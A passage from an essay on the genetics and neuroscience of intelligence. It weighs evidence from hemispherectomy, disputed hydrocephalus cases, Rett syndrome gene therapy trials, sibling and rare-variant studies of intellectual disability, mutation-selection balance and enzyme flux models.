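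*The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* reviews results for a disease that inflames one hemisphere of the brain. In a 2024 study of 44 patients, 64 percent had stable cognitive function after surgery. In a smaller 2015 study, all six patients recovered a verbal IQ above 70, which the review calls normal, although the population average is 100.

*Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* gives a better idea of the range of outcomes. Six of the 23 patients had cognitive impairments so severe that they could not take part in ordinary social life. The others attended a normal school or one adapted to their physical disability, and two of them finished university. The surgeons had no developmental test scores from before or after the operation, so they could not measure any loss it caused.

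A stable score after surgery does not mean that one hemisphere works as well as two. Seizures and the underlying disease had often already damaged the removed hemisphere and held back the child's development. *Cognitive performance in distinct groups of children undergoing epilepsy surgery*, a study of 203 children who had various operations, found that IQ before surgery strongly predicted IQ afterwards. The operation may therefore remove tissue that was contributing little, or even interfering with the healthy side.

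Selection also makes some results look better than they are. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* enrolled 34 people who had undergone hemispherotomy, but nine could not complete the brain scans. The final analysis covered 22, and the exclusions probably removed some of the most impaired people. In 17 of the 22, the cause of the epilepsy was present before birth, so the healthy hemisphere may have had years to take over functions before the operation.

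Results in adulthood are less encouraging. Gwern Branwen's essay *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* cites a 2013 study in which only five of 24 adults who had undergone hemispherectomy had paid work. Some of this low employment is due to paralysis and continuing epilepsy rather than low intelligence.

### The disputed cases of hydrocephalus

A more famous claim concerns hydrocephalus, in which excess fluid enlarges the brain's internal cavities and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. In the 1970s the British paediatrician John Lorber scanned about 600 people with the condition. *Long-term memory*, a paper by Donald Forsdyke, repeats Lorber's report that fluid filled 95 percent of the skull in 60 of these people, yet half of the 60 had above-average IQs. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. According to Lorber, the tissue lining the student's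 skull was about a millimetre thick, instead of the normal 4.5 centimetres.

Lorber never published these data in a peer-reviewed journal, as Reville acknowledges in a sympathetic newspaper column, *Maybe our brains aren't so important after all*. The story spread through a television documentary and a 1980 article in *Science* by the journalist Roger Lewin. Nobody outside Lorber's group can check which IQ test the student took, or when.

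*Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* summarises further objections by the anthropologist John Hawks, including that scanners of the 1970s could not reliably measure a layer one millimetre thick. In a rough calculation that treats the skull as a sphere of 1,400 millilitres, a 1-millimetre lining contains about 60 millilitres of tissue and a 3-millimetre lining about 175, so an error of two millimetres would nearly triple the estimate. Lorber himself said that the student's brain might weigh 50 grams or 150.

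Brain volume is also an uncertain guide to how many neurons remain. Fluid that builds up slowly can stretch and compress tissue without destroying all of it. Hawks notes that nobody has shown a large loss of grey matter in the people with normal ability. He also doubts the reported scores. They would mean that about half of Lorber's most severely affected group had above-average IQs, as in the general population, although many of its members had severe disabilities.

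The student's case is also unlikely to be typical. A doctor must have had some reason to send him to a hydrocephalus specialist, and Lorber was looking for people who had done surprisingly well. Other high scores are hard to find. In 2007, Feuillet and colleagues described a French man with very large fluid-filled cavities in his brain. He worked as a civil servant and had a family, but his IQ was 75. Another paper that Forsdyke cited in support used images copied from elsewhere, and the journal retracted it.

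A rat known as R222 is a better-documented example of resilience. *Life without a brain* reports that researchers scanning a group of two-year-old rats found by chance that fluid had replaced much of R222's brain. The rat's weight, movement and spatial memory were normal. But a rat in a cage has few problems to solve, and these tests provide little evidence about human reasoning.

Children with hydranencephaly, whose cerebral hemispheres are mostly or entirely missing rather than compressed, are profoundly disabled. The credible evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that a brain can adapt to severe distortion, and sometimes to the loss of a hemisphere, particularly when the change is slow or comes early. In such cases, healthy tissue can reorganise and take over lost functions. This is harder in a genetic disorder that affects cells throughout the brain, because no region is unaffected.

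### Rett syndrome and the restored gene

A brain can also have most of its cells and still work badly. Researchers can use Rett syndrome to test whether such a brain can be repaired. According to *MeCP2 as a genome-wide modulator*, the syndrome affects about one in 10,000 to 15,000 girls, nearly always with no family history. Affected girls seem to develop normally for 6 to 18 months, then lose speech and the purposeful use of their hands. Most have a severe intellectual disability.

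The usual cause of Rett syndrome is a loss-of-function variant in one copy of MECP2, a gene on the X chromosome. Its protein, MeCP2, attaches to DNA that has been methylated, the same chemical change that silences the gene in fragile X syndrome. MeCP2 influences how tightly a cell packs its DNA and how active many genes are. Only some of an affected girl's neurons have working MeCP2, as with FMRP in women with fragile X syndrome.

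Neurons do not die in Rett syndrome, but they are abnormal in shape (*Whole brain delivery of an instability-prone Mecp2 transgene*). In mice without the MeCP2 protein, the cell bodies are smaller and more tightly packed, which probably makes the brain smaller. The mice show no outward symptoms before four weeks of age, but the review *Rett syndrome* reports subtle defects in gene activity and signalling around birth.

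Too much MeCP2 is also harmful. Boys with an extra copy of the gene typically have a severe intellectual disability, very little speech and often seizures. Chahrour and Zoghbi (2007) note that a loss of MeCP2 and an excess of it cause similar neurological problems. In the 2008 experiments, most of the affected genes became less active when MeCP2 was missing and more active when there was too much. Neurons apparently need the activity of these genes to stay within a certain range, and either change in MeCP2 pushes many of the genes outside it.

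Guy, Gan and colleagues tested whether restoring the protein could help after symptoms had appeared (*Reversal of Neurological Defects in a Mouse Model of Rett Syndrome*, 2007). They inserted a stretch of DNA that blocked the mouse version of MECP2. The mice carried an enzyme that could cut out the block only after an injection of the drug tamoxifen. Until then, male mice were like mice with no working gene, which develop tremors, irregular breathing and an unsteady gait and die at 8 to 12 weeks.

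*Treating Rett syndrome* reports that when researchers injected the mice with tamoxifen after symptoms had begun, the gene's activity rose to about 80 percent of normal, the neurological symptoms receded and the mice had a normal lifespan. The treatment worked even in mature adults, so their brains had developed enough of the normal structure to work once MeCP2 was present. Much of the impairment in these mice came from the continuing lack of this protein rather than from permanent errors in brain development.

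Reactivating the gene restored most of the animals' function and worked better earlier in life (*Molecular Systems Biology of Neurodevelopmental Disorders, Rett Syndrome as an Archetype*). *Developmental Dynamics of Rett Syndrome* describes recovery after late reactivation as partial. Full recovery also seems to require close to the normal amount of MeCP2 in enough neurons (*Unconventional Transcriptional Response to Environmental Enrichment in a Mouse Model*). The main improvements were in movement, breathing and survival, so the experiment is not direct evidence that higher cognition would recover in people.

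### Gene therapy in people with Rett syndrome

Two companies are testing whether the mouse result holds in people. Both use a harmless virus to deliver a working MECP2 gene to the brain and spinal cord, with added controls meant to keep cells from making too much of the protein.

Taysha Gene Therapies (2026) reported results for 12 patients aged 6 to 21, at least a year after a single dose. All 12 had gained or regained at least one developmental milestone from a list of 28, such as walking with support or speaking in meaningful phrases. They reached 31 milestones in total, and the company also counted 279 other gains or improvements in skills, about 23 per patient. Based on records of untreated patients, the company expects only 6.7 percent to gain a milestone without treatment, or about one in a group of 12.

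Neurogene (2026) reported that ten patients had gained 47 milestones in total, 12 to 30 months after treatment. Every patient gained at least one and none lost any. The two trials differ in their patients, length of follow-up and lists of milestones, so the higher average here does not show that this therapy works better.

Neither trial had a placebo group, so families and doctors knew that the patients had received the therapy. Hope or extra practice could have affected what patients tried to do and how others rated it. Taysha Gene Therapies had independent raters judge the milestones from video, which reduces but does not remove this problem. Still, patients at this stage of Rett syndrome gain new skills so rarely that a real effect is likely.

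The therapies also carry risks. Neurogene (2024) stopped using a dose three times as high after a patient had a serious reaction to it, and she later died. In June 2026, Taysha Gene Therapies reported no serious adverse events related to its treatment. In its November statement, the company made the narrower claim that there were no "severe" ones among 33 patients (Taysha Gene Therapies).

Both companies have finished treating patients in their main trials, which also lack control groups. Taysha Gene Therapies expects interim results from 17 patients in the first half of 2027. Neurogene expects results from 25 in the second half, and will count the trial as a success if at least nine respond.

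The human results so far agree with the mouse experiment in that patients can gain skills years after the disorder began, so some of the brain's capacity must have survived. But the patients' recovery looks less complete. They have improved in many skills but gained only a few milestones each, while many of the mice came close to normal. The virus probably reaches only some of the cells that need the gene, whereas tamoxifen switched it on throughout the mouse's body. The patients had also missed years of learning. Neither company has reported a change in IQ, so the size of any gain in intelligence is unknown.

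### Three sizes that do not match

A "small difference" can mean a small change in DNA, a small physical change in the brain, or a small loss of ability. The table compares the three.

| Condition | Change in DNA | Physical change in the brain | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down syndrome | An extra chromosome, about 45 million letters | Volume about 20% lower; cerebellum especially small | Average IQ around 50 |
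| Fragile X syndrome, males | Often 500 or more extra letters | Nearly normal to the naked eye; immature spines | Usually moderate to severe disability |
| ASPM microcephaly | As little as one letter in each copy of a gene | About half the usual volume of neocortex | Mild to severe disability |
| Phenylketonuria, untreated | As little as one letter in each copy of a gene | Too little myelin; impaired growth of the cortex | IQ usually below 50 |
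| Phenylketonuria, treated early | The same | Subtler white-matter differences | IQ usually in the ordinary range |
| Rett syndrome | As little as one letter in one copy of a gene | Abnormal neurons, but no cell death | Usually severe disability |
| Hemispherectomy | None | One hemisphere removed | From severe disability to a university degree |

The size of a genetic change, the size of the resulting change in the brain, and the severity of the cognitive impairment don't reliably predict one another. The change in DNA is millions of times larger in Down syndrome than in ASPM microcephaly, but ASPM microcephaly reduces the size of the cortex far more. The brain of a man with fragile X syndrome looks closer to normal to the naked eye than that of a person with Down syndrome, yet he may well have a lower IQ. Two people with phenylketonuria can have identical PAH variants but very different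 brains and abilities.

Advocates of the narrow-range argument therefore cannot infer from a difference of a few DNA letters that two brains are nearly alike. A large gap in ability also doesn't show how much the brains differ physically, let alone how much design effort it would take to get from one to the other. Fragile X and Rett syndromes fit the idea of an "engine tweak" best, because the brain's general layout survives and, at least in Rett syndrome, restoring one protein can bring back some lost function. ASPM microcephaly and untreated phenylketonuria fit it badly, because a tiny change in DNA has led to much less cortex in the first and badly damaged white matter in the second.

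## How much low and ordinary intelligence owes to harmful mutations

Fragile X syndrome, Down syndrome and the other conditions described so far affect few people. An advocate of the narrow-range argument can use them as evidence about the whole human range only if ordinary differences in intelligence have the same kind of cause, and most do not. Rare mutations with large effects probably cause most severe intellectual disability. They play a smaller part in mild disability, and the ones geneticists can measure account for only about 1 percent of the differences in intelligence in the general population. Common variants account for far more, but whether they count as damage is disputed.

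### The siblings of people with intellectual disability

In 1938 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed that most intellectual disability is the low end of ordinary variation, while severe disability has separate causes. Researchers can test this by looking at siblings' scores. If a person's low score comes from many small genetic and social influences, siblings will share some of them and should also score below average. If it comes from a de novo mutation or a lack of oxygen at birth, siblings should have ordinary scores.

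Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues made this comparison with military records in *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum* (2015). Sweden and Israel tested nearly all young men before compulsory service and gave each a score from 1 to 9. The researchers counted the lowest score, which about 3 percent of men received, as mild disability, and used medical diagnoses to identify severe disability. They found 400 Swedish and 297 Israeli pairs of brothers in which one had a severe disability and the other did not. The table gives the average scores, also converted to IQ, with each country's average set at 100.

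| Group | Sweden, score | Sweden, IQ | Israel, score | Israel, IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in general | 5.10 | 100 | 5.49 | 100 |
| Brothers of men with mild disability | 3.31 | 86 | 3.36 | 84 |
| Brothers of men with severe disability | 5.17 | 101 | 4.90 | 95 |

In Sweden, the men with mild disability were 4.10 steps below the average and their brothers were 1.79 steps below it, or 44 percent as far. If severe disability followed the same pattern, the brothers of men with an IQ of 35 would average about 71 (100 − 0.44 × 65), but their actual average was close to 100. *Thinking positively*, a review of research on high intelligence, gives similar figures of about 85 for siblings of people with mild disability and 100 for siblings of people with severe disability.

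The gap of 0.59 steps between these Israeli brothers and the population is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though Reichenberg and colleagues call the scores indistinguishable. Some causes of severe disability in Israel may therefore also affect siblings. Still, an average of 95 is much closer to 100 than to 71.

A study of Swedish twins provided more evidence about mild disability. The identical twins of men with the lowest score averaged about 76 on the IQ scale, and the fraternal twins about 82. From this difference, the researchers attributed 46 percent of the low scorers' deficit to genes and 30 percent to the environment that twins share. For the whole range of scores, the figures were 55 and 28 percent. This similarity fits Penrose's idea, though the percentages could also be similar if the genes behind low scores differed from those behind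 the rest of the range. The study had too few twins with severe disability for a similar analysis.

The study has two other limits. A very low score on an army test is not enough for a diagnosis, because the test does not measure everyday skills and some recruits may not have tried. The comparison for severe disability also left out families in which both brothers were severely disabled. In a recessive disorder, three out of four siblings are unaffected on average, so families with such disorders could also supply brothers with ordinary scores. The result shows that severe disability usually has a cause that unaffected siblings do not share, but it does not show that the cause is a new mutation.

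A 2022 Swedish study, *Familial risk and heritability of intellectual disability*, makes the boundary between mild and severe disability look less sharp. Larsson, Lichtenstein and colleagues used records of about 4.2 million people, of whom 37,787 had a diagnosis of intellectual disability, to calculate how much more likely a person was to have the diagnosis if a sibling had it.

| Severity of the sibling's disability | Increase in risk |
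|---|---|
| Mild | 9.15 times |
| Moderate | 8.13 times |
| Severe | 6.80 times |
| Profound | 5.88 times |

The risk falls gradually and is still high at the bottom of the table. This is compatible with the military data. About 0.9 percent of people in the study had a diagnosis, so 6.80 times the risk means that roughly 6 in 100 siblings of people with severe disability had one too. The other 94 could have ordinary ability.

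Larsson and colleagues also estimated that genes account for 95 percent of the variation in people's liability to intellectual disability. In a commentary on the study, *The origins of intellectual disability*, Plomin (2022) points out that this figure depends heavily on 400 pairs of twins. When one identical twin had a disability, the other did too in 73 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for fraternal twins. Plomin finds this gap puzzlingly large and suggests that interactions between genes might explain it. De novo mutations could also contribute, because a new mutation in the egg or sperm is present in both identical twins but usually in only one of two fraternal twins. Twin studies count the effect of such a mutation as genetic, although neither parent has it.

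### New mutations in severe disability

A newborn has about 60 new (de novo) mutations, according to *History of the methodology of disease gene identification*, and the number rises by about 1.5 for each additional year of the father's age. Only about 1.5 percent of the genome codes for proteins, so on average about one of the 60 is in that part. Finding a new coding mutation in a child with a disability is therefore weak evidence by itself that the mutation caused it. Geneticists also need to know whether the mutation is likely to damage the gene and whether damage to that gene has caused disability in other people.

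Gilissen, Hehir-Kwa and colleagues sequenced the whole genomes of 50 patients and their unaffected parents (*Genome sequencing identifies major causes of severe intellectual disability*, 2014). All the patients had an IQ below 50, including 31 below 30, and earlier genetic tests had not found a cause. The researchers identified 84 de novo coding mutations (ones not inherited from either parent), or 1.7 per patient, and more of these disabled a gene than chance would predict. They reached a firm diagnosis for 21 patients. The cause was a de novo mutation in 20 of them and a recessive disorder in the other.

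Because these were the cases that earlier tests had failed to solve, the share for severe disability as a whole is higher than 21 in 50. In the larger group from which the patients came, a test for deletions and duplications had explained 12 percent of cases. Sequencing only the protein-coding DNA had then explained 27 percent of the remainder, and whole-genome sequencing explained 42 percent of what was still left:

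12 + (0.27 × 88) + (0.42 × 64) ≈ 63 percent

Gilissen and colleagues estimate the total at 62 percent, with 60 percent from de novo changes and 2 percent from recessive inheritance. The estimate assumes that the patients at each stage were typical of those still undiagnosed. None of the 50 had a family history of intellectual disability, which would make inherited causes look rarer than they are. For developmental disorders in general, *Federated analysis of autosomal recessive coding variants in 29,745 developmental disorder patients* reports that sequencing typically diagnoses only 30 to 40 percent of patients.

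Researchers find new disease genes by pooling data from thousands of families. They use the mutation rate to calculate how many new mutations each gene should have by chance in that many children, then look for genes with many more. One study of more than 30,000 children and their parents found 28 additional disease genes this way. *Bayesian estimation of gene constraint from an evolutionary model with gene features* uses the same kind of comparison in 31,058 patients to examine the tenth of genes from which natural selection removes damaging variants most strongly.

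The number of known genes for intellectual disability has grown quickly. Gilissen and colleagues listed 528 in 2014. In late 2024, according to *Biallelic variants in GTF3C3 result in an autosomal recessive disorder*, the expert database SysNDD listed 1,120 recessive, 685 dominant and 141 X-linked genes, a total of 1,946, though a gene can appear in more than one category. *Systematic analysis of genetic and phenotypic characteristics reveals antisense oligonucleotide therapy potential* merged several databases in 2025 and counted 1,773 different genes for neurodevelopmental disorders, a somewhat broader group. That is about 9 percent of all human genes. Some of the growth reflects looser criteria, since the 2014 list required mutations in at least five patients.

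### Rare and common variants in the same person

A Finnish study shows that it is too simple to attribute severe disability to rare mutations and mild disability to common variants, although the sibling studies might suggest that division. *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden* (Urpa, Kurki and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,096 people from northern Finland with intellectual disability or a related developmental disorder of unknown cause. About half had mild intellectual disability.

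The researchers looked for rare, probably damaging variants in 1,142 genes known to affect the brain or cognition. They found such variants in 32 percent of people with moderate, severe or profound disability, and in 24 percent of people with mild or unspecified disability. *Clinical and genetic characterization of intellectual disability*, a clinical study from 2026, found single-gene causes in 21 percent of the more severe cases and 13 percent of the mild ones. Both studies found rare variants more often in the more severe cases, but the difference was modest.

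Some of these variants may not be the cause of the disability, since nearly 5 percent of the Finnish comparison group also had a rare damaging variant in one of these genes. But the study left out people whose doctors had already found a cause, so it probably underestimates how often rare variants contribute to severe disability.

Urpa and colleagues also calculated each person's polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many common variants on a trait such as intelligence. People with mild disability and those with more severe disability both tended to have lower scores than the comparison group. A rare damaging variant increased the likelihood of disability by about the same factor whether a person's polygenic score was high or low, and a low score increased it whether or not the person had such a variant.

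This result fits Schmitt and colleagues' proposed account of fragile X syndrome, in which losing one protein lowers every patient's score but the ordinary genetic differences remain. But the evidence is weaker for severe disability than for mild. When the researchers analysed the more severe cases separately, common variants had a smaller effect, perhaps because there were too few patients.

Plomin describes the 90 percent of people whose disability is mild or moderate as the low end of the normal distribution. The Finnish results suggest that some of them are there because of a rare variant. Plomin predicted that people with a disability due to a de novo mutation would have higher polygenic scores than other people with a disability, because the mutation could cause the disability without an unfavourable set of common variants. In Finland, patients with a rare damaging variant tended to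 have slightly higher scores than those without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Rare variants in the general population

Many people carry a rare harmful variant but have no diagnosis. *Cognitive performance and functional outcomes of carriers of pathogenic copy number variants* (Kendall, Bracher-Smith and colleagues, 2019) covers 420,247 members of UK Biobank, a research project that recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69. The researchers chose 33 deletions and duplications, most with known links to developmental disorders, and excluded anyone diagnosed with intellectual disability, autism or schizophrenia.

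On average, the variants lowered scores on seven short cognitive tests by 0.13 standard deviations, equivalent to 2 IQ points. The most harmful variants, including the 16p11.2 deletion on chromosome 16, lowered scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 points. Nine of the 33 variants had no significant effect on any test or on education, occupation, income or neighbourhood deprivation. Of the 118 significant effects in the study, 117 were harmful, and the one favourable effect had the weakest statistical support.

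These averages probably understate the harm, because the study excluded the most affected people and volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population. Molloy, Quigley and colleagues (2023) note in *A review of the cognitive impact* that the 0.13 figure weights each test equally, although far more people took some tests than others. They also report that a deletion lowers nonverbal IQ about three times as much as a duplication of similarly sensitive genes.

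To find how much such variants add to the differences among people, one has to consider how many people have them. According to Molloy and colleagues, 15,954 participants, or 3.8 percent, had one of the 33. If a share p of people lose a standard deviations each, the resulting share of variance is

p(1 − p)a² = 0.038 × 0.962 × 0.13² ≈ 0.0006

or 0.06 percent. This is rough, because the more harmful variants are also rarer, but even twice the average loss would give only about a quarter of 1 percent.

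Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, measured the effect of smaller rare changes within genes. Their main analysis used 6,495 children from a birth cohort in the Bristol area, who took IQ tests at ages 4, 8 and 16. For each child, the researchers identified the genes with a rare loss-of-function variant or another probably damaging change, then added up the estimated strength of natural selection against damage to each of those genes. Children with a higher total had lower IQs. A similar total for rare changes that leave the protein unaltered was not associated with IQ, as expected if damage to proteins was responsible for the lower IQs.

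| Influence on IQ | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Rare damaging variants in genes, at age 4 | 1.40% |
| Rare variants in genes, in adults | about 1% |
| Premature birth, at age 4 | 0.35% |
| Mother's illness during pregnancy, at age 4 | 0.18% |
| Common variants, in adults | about 20% |

If people differed only in the rare variants, the standard deviation of IQ at age 4 would be about 1.8 points instead of 15 (√0.014 × 15 ≈ 1.8). With only common variants, it would be about 6.7 points. A single damaging variant can lower a person's IQ by far more than 1.8 points, but rare variants account for only 1.4% of the variance because few people have the most harmful ones.

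The effect of rare variants also changed with age. At age 4, loss-of-function variants were 3.9 times as strongly associated with IQ near the bottom of the range (about 75) as near the top (about 125). By age 16 this difference had disappeared, and the average effect was smaller. This could help explain why a parent can seem unaffected by a variant that causes disability in their child. But only 1,012 children took the test at age 4, and the researchers estimated many of the missing scores from other information.

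Inherited rare variants explained 3.5 times as much of the variance in IQ as new (de novo) ones. Clinicians see the reverse, because patients with severe disability often have a new mutation. Both findings make sense if the variants parents pass on are mostly milder.

Harmful mutations could account for more than the 1 percent figure suggests, because it leaves out large deletions and duplications and rare variants outside genes, and the researchers could not estimate the effect of each variant separately. Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 60 percent of the variation in adult intelligence, so common variants and rare coding variants together leave a large part unexplained. In 2018 David Hill and colleagues studied about 20,000 members of Scottish families and attributed more than half of the genetic variation in intelligence to variants that standard studies of common variants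 detect poorly. Many of those variants are probably rare, though not necessarily harmful.

### The balance between mutation and selection

Harmful variants persist because new mutations keep replacing those that natural selection removes. A short calculation shows how common they should be and how much they could contribute to differences in intelligence.

Let q be the share of a gene's copies in the population that are damaged. In each generation, mutation damages a fraction u of the working copies. Since nearly all copies work, this adds about u to q. Selection reduces q because people with damaged copies have fewer children on average. Suppose that having two damaged copies reduces the number of children by a fraction s, and having one causes a fraction h of that loss. When damaged copies are rare, almost everyone who has one also has a working copy, so selection removes about hs × q in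 each generation. The two processes balance when

u = hs × q, so that q = u/(hs)

If each damaged copy lowers intelligence by a standard deviations, the gene's contribution to the variance follows from the number of damaged copies a person has. That number has a variance of 2q(1 − q), or almost exactly 2q when q is small. The contribution is therefore

2qa² = 2ua²/(hs)

The formula does not cover fully recessive disorders such as phenylketonuria. In these disorders, selection acts only on people with two damaged copies of the gene, so damaged copies can become much more common.

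Here is an illustrative example, with round numbers rather than measurements. Suppose that u is 0.00001, hs is 0.1, a is 0.3 standard deviations, and 5,000 genes affect intelligence in this way. Then

q = 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001

variance per gene = 2 × 0.0001 × 0.3² = 0.000018

total variance = 5,000 × 0.000018 = 0.09

so harmful mutations would account for 9 percent of the variation in intelligence. The average person would have one damaged copy among the 5,000 genes (5,000 × 2 × 0.0001 = 1), and about 37 percent of people would have none.

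The value of u used here, 0.00001, is probably too high. Each child has about one new coding mutation, which could fall in any of about 40,000 gene copies, so the rate is about 0.000025 per copy. Setting u to 0.00001 therefore assumes that two in five of these mutations seriously damage the gene. The result also depends strongly on the other assumptions, which the next table varies one at a time.

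| Change to the example | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| u is 0.000001 | 0.9% |
| a is 0.1 | 1% |
| 1,000 genes | 1.8% |
| hs is 0.01 | 90% |

The last row is unrealistic because it leaves almost no room for common variants or the environment. It comes from making selection ten times weaker while keeping the harm to intelligence the same, but in reality weaker selection goes with less harm. Malawsky and colleagues report a strong linear relationship in UK Biobank between the strength of selection on a gene and the effect of its loss-of-function variants on a reasoning test, with a slope of −0.81. If the slope is in standard deviations of the test score, which is the natural reading, a gene with an hs of 0.1 would have an a of about 0.08, not 0.3. The example would then give about 0.7 percent of the variance, close to the 1 percent measured in adults. However, the test takes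 only two minutes, and random error in such a short test tends to make effects look smaller.

The copy number variants in UK Biobank also suggest that selection is stronger than the example assumes. People with the 16p11.2 deletion scored up to 0.4 standard deviations below average and had about one fewer child than the average of 1.8, which would make hs about 0.55. With these values for a and hs, the example's 9 percent becomes 3 percent. But this deletion removes many genes at once, and family size in modern Britain may be a poor guide to selection in the past.

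Strong selection keeps the most harmful mutations so rare that they add little to the overall variation in intelligence. If one person in 1,000 had a disorder that lowered IQ by four standard deviations, or 60 points, this would add only about 1.6 percent to the variance (0.001 × 4² = 0.016). The janitor at the lower end of Yudkowsky's diagram is therefore unlikely to be there mostly because of a disorder like those in the earlier sections. He probably has an unfavourable combination of common variants and circumstances, perhaps with a mildly harmful rare variant or two.

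### Whether common variants are also damage

If common variants were also mostly mildly damaging, that would support Grace's suggestion that the most intelligent people are better instances of a common design. In 2007 the psychologists Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller argued that a balance between mutation and selection explains why people still differ genetically in intelligence. On this view, everyone has many slightly harmful mutations, and more intelligent people have fewer of them or less harmful ones.

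The formula for rare variants cannot directly explain common ones. A particular DNA letter mutates about once in 100 million copies per generation. For new mutations to keep a harmful version of that letter at a frequency of 20 percent, hs would have to be 0.00000001 / 0.2 = 0.00000005. Selection that weak has practically no effect. The effective size of the human population over most of its history is usually estimated at about 10,000, and in a population that size, chance outweighs selection whenever hs is below about 0.00005. A variant with a frequency of 20 percent must therefore have become common by chance or because it had some benefit, though it may still lower intelligence slightly.

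There is evidence that selection has acted against some of these variants. In 2018 Jian Zeng and colleagues found that rarer variants tended to have larger effects on educational attainment, as expected if selection had kept the more harmful ones from spreading. Malawsky and colleagues found that the genes implicated by studies of common variants and education also contributed disproportionately to the effect of rare damaging variants on IQ. Common variants may therefore cause small changes in some of the same genes that rare mutations disable. But a small change in a gene's activity is not necessarily damage. Every common variant linked to intelligence has one version associated with higher scores and another with lower scores, and that difference alone does not show that the lower-scoring version is defective.

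Other results fit the theory of Penke and his co-authors less well. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that Icelanders with more of the variants linked to longer education had slightly fewer children, so recent selection has favoured the opposite versions. This is weak evidence about selection over the thousands of years in which the variants became common. Molloy and colleagues describe several population studies, and a combined analysis of nine studies, in which people with more or longer deletions and duplications did not have lower intelligence. But many of these changes affect no important gene, and studies that count only changes to sensitive genes do find an effect.

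Older fathers pass on more new mutations, but in the illustrative example this should barely lower their children's intelligence. A father who is 20 years older passes on about 30 more new mutations, of which about 0.45 fall in coding DNA. If two in five of those damage a gene, a quarter of genes affect intelligence, and damage to one of those genes lowers it by 0.3 standard deviations, the expected loss is 0.45 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014 standard deviations, or 0.2 IQ points. In 2014 Ruben Arslan, Penke and colleagues looked for lower scores among the children of older fathers in Minnesota families and found no robust effect, but the study was far too small to detect a loss of that size.

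Plomin, by contrast, attributes ability across the normal range, including most mild disability, to thousands of "tiny inherited DNA differences", and does not describe these common variants as damage. His commentary does not discuss how selection has acted on them, so it offers an alternative description but does not test the mutation theory. Current evidence supports a limited version of that theory, in which past selection has worked against some of the variants that lower intelligence. Nobody has shown that most common variants are harmful mutations. To do so, researchers would have to identify which DNA change at each location is responsible, which version is newer, and what it does to the gene.

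## Why a random change is more likely to harm than to help

A single genetic change can lower a person's IQ by 50 points, but there are three general reasons to doubt that another small change could raise it by 50, as an advocate of the narrow-range argument might expect. Every step in a chemical pathway limits its output, so improving one step achieves little. Many genes already make close to the best amount of their product, so making more or less can do harm. And a mutation usually affects several traits and seldom improves them all.

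### Enzymes in series

Cells make most of their chemicals in several steps, each with its own enzyme. Kacser and Burns (1981), in *The Molecular Basis of Dominance*, pointed out that these enzymes do not work in isolation, because each one acts on what another has produced. In the simplest version of their model, the flux J, the rate at which the pathway delivers its final product, is

J = C / (1/E₁ + 1/E₂ + … + 1/Eₙ)

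Here Eᵢ is the activity of enzyme i, and C is a constant that depends on the supply of starting material. Each 1/Eᵢ is like a resistance in an electrical circuit. The resistances add up, and the weakest enzyme contributes the largest one.

Suppose a pathway has ten enzymes, each with an activity of 1. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Activity of one enzyme | Sum of the ten resistances | Flux |
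|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 100% |
| Doubled | 9.5 | 105% |
| Unlimited | 9 | 111% |
| Halved | 11 | 91% |
| Cut to 1% | 109 | 9% |
| None | Infinite | 0% |

Even a perfect enzyme would increase the pathway's flux by only 11 percent, while a missing one would stop it. If a mutation were equally likely to double or halve the enzyme's activity, the flux would fall by about 2 percent on average.

Kacser and Burns used this model to explain why one working copy of an enzyme's gene is often enough. With n equal enzymes, halving the activity of one leaves n/(n + 1) of the flux, which is 50 percent for a single enzyme, 91 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. This is consistent with phenylketonuria, where carriers have roughly half the normal enzyme capacity but are unaffected.

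The model explains why gains are small but not why they are rare. They are rare because an enzyme has to fold into a particular shape to work, and a random change to a working shape is much more likely to spoil it than to improve it. If mutations strengthened enzymes as often as they weakened them, half would increase the flux.

### Objections to the flux model

Researchers can measure how much one enzyme matters by reducing it slightly and seeing how far the flux falls. The control coefficient is the proportional fall in flux divided by the proportional fall in the enzyme. In the example above, each enzyme has a coefficient of 0.1, and the ten coefficients add up to 1. According to Kacser and Burns's theory, the coefficients in a pathway always add up to 1, so in a long pathway most of them must be small.

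Bagheri-Chaichian, Hermisson and colleagues argue in *The control of phenotype* that this rule does not apply to mutations, which change an enzyme by a finite amount instead of an infinitely small one. In the ten-enzyme example, halving one enzyme lowers the flux by 9.1 percent, so the coefficient for that change is 9.1/50 = 0.18, and the ten coefficients add up to 1.8. For doubling, they add up to only 0.53. The rule therefore doesn't imply that mutations have small effects, although in this example halving an enzyme still has only a small effect.

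Saturation is a more serious difficulty for the simple formula, which assumes that an enzyme works faster whenever it has more material to work on. In fact, every enzyme has a maximum rate. Suppose a pathway has plenty of starting material and two enzymes with maximum rates of 100 and 200. The flux can't exceed 100, so halving the first enzyme halves the flux, and a person with one working copy of that gene would not be protected. But doubling the first enzyme could also double the flux. If both enzymes instead have a maximum of 100, halving either one halves the flux, while doubling either one adds nothing. Saturation can therefore remove the imbalance between harm and benefit or make it more extreme, depending on whether the pathway has a single bottleneck.

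In 1987 Athel Cornish-Bowden showed that carriers would not be protected if each enzyme in a pathway had a lower maximum rate than the one before it. Kacser replied that such an arrangement was very unlikely to arise by chance. Other critics pointed to feedback, in which a pathway's product changes the activity of its enzymes. Bagheri-Chaichian and colleagues conclude that the protection of carriers may have evolved, rather than being an automatic property of pathways.

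The shape of the curve matters more than its origin for whether a change harms or helps. *Tobacco 'antisense' lines with a stepwise reduction in Rubisco*, an article on photosynthesis, notes that the flux typically falls more steeply as an experimenter removes more of an enzyme. In the ten-enzyme example, the first halving lowers the flux by 9 percentage points and the next lowers it by another 14. The article also describes an exception, in which two pathways compete for the same material and reducing an enzyme in one can increase the flux through the other. Damage to a gene can therefore sometimes produce more of something useful.

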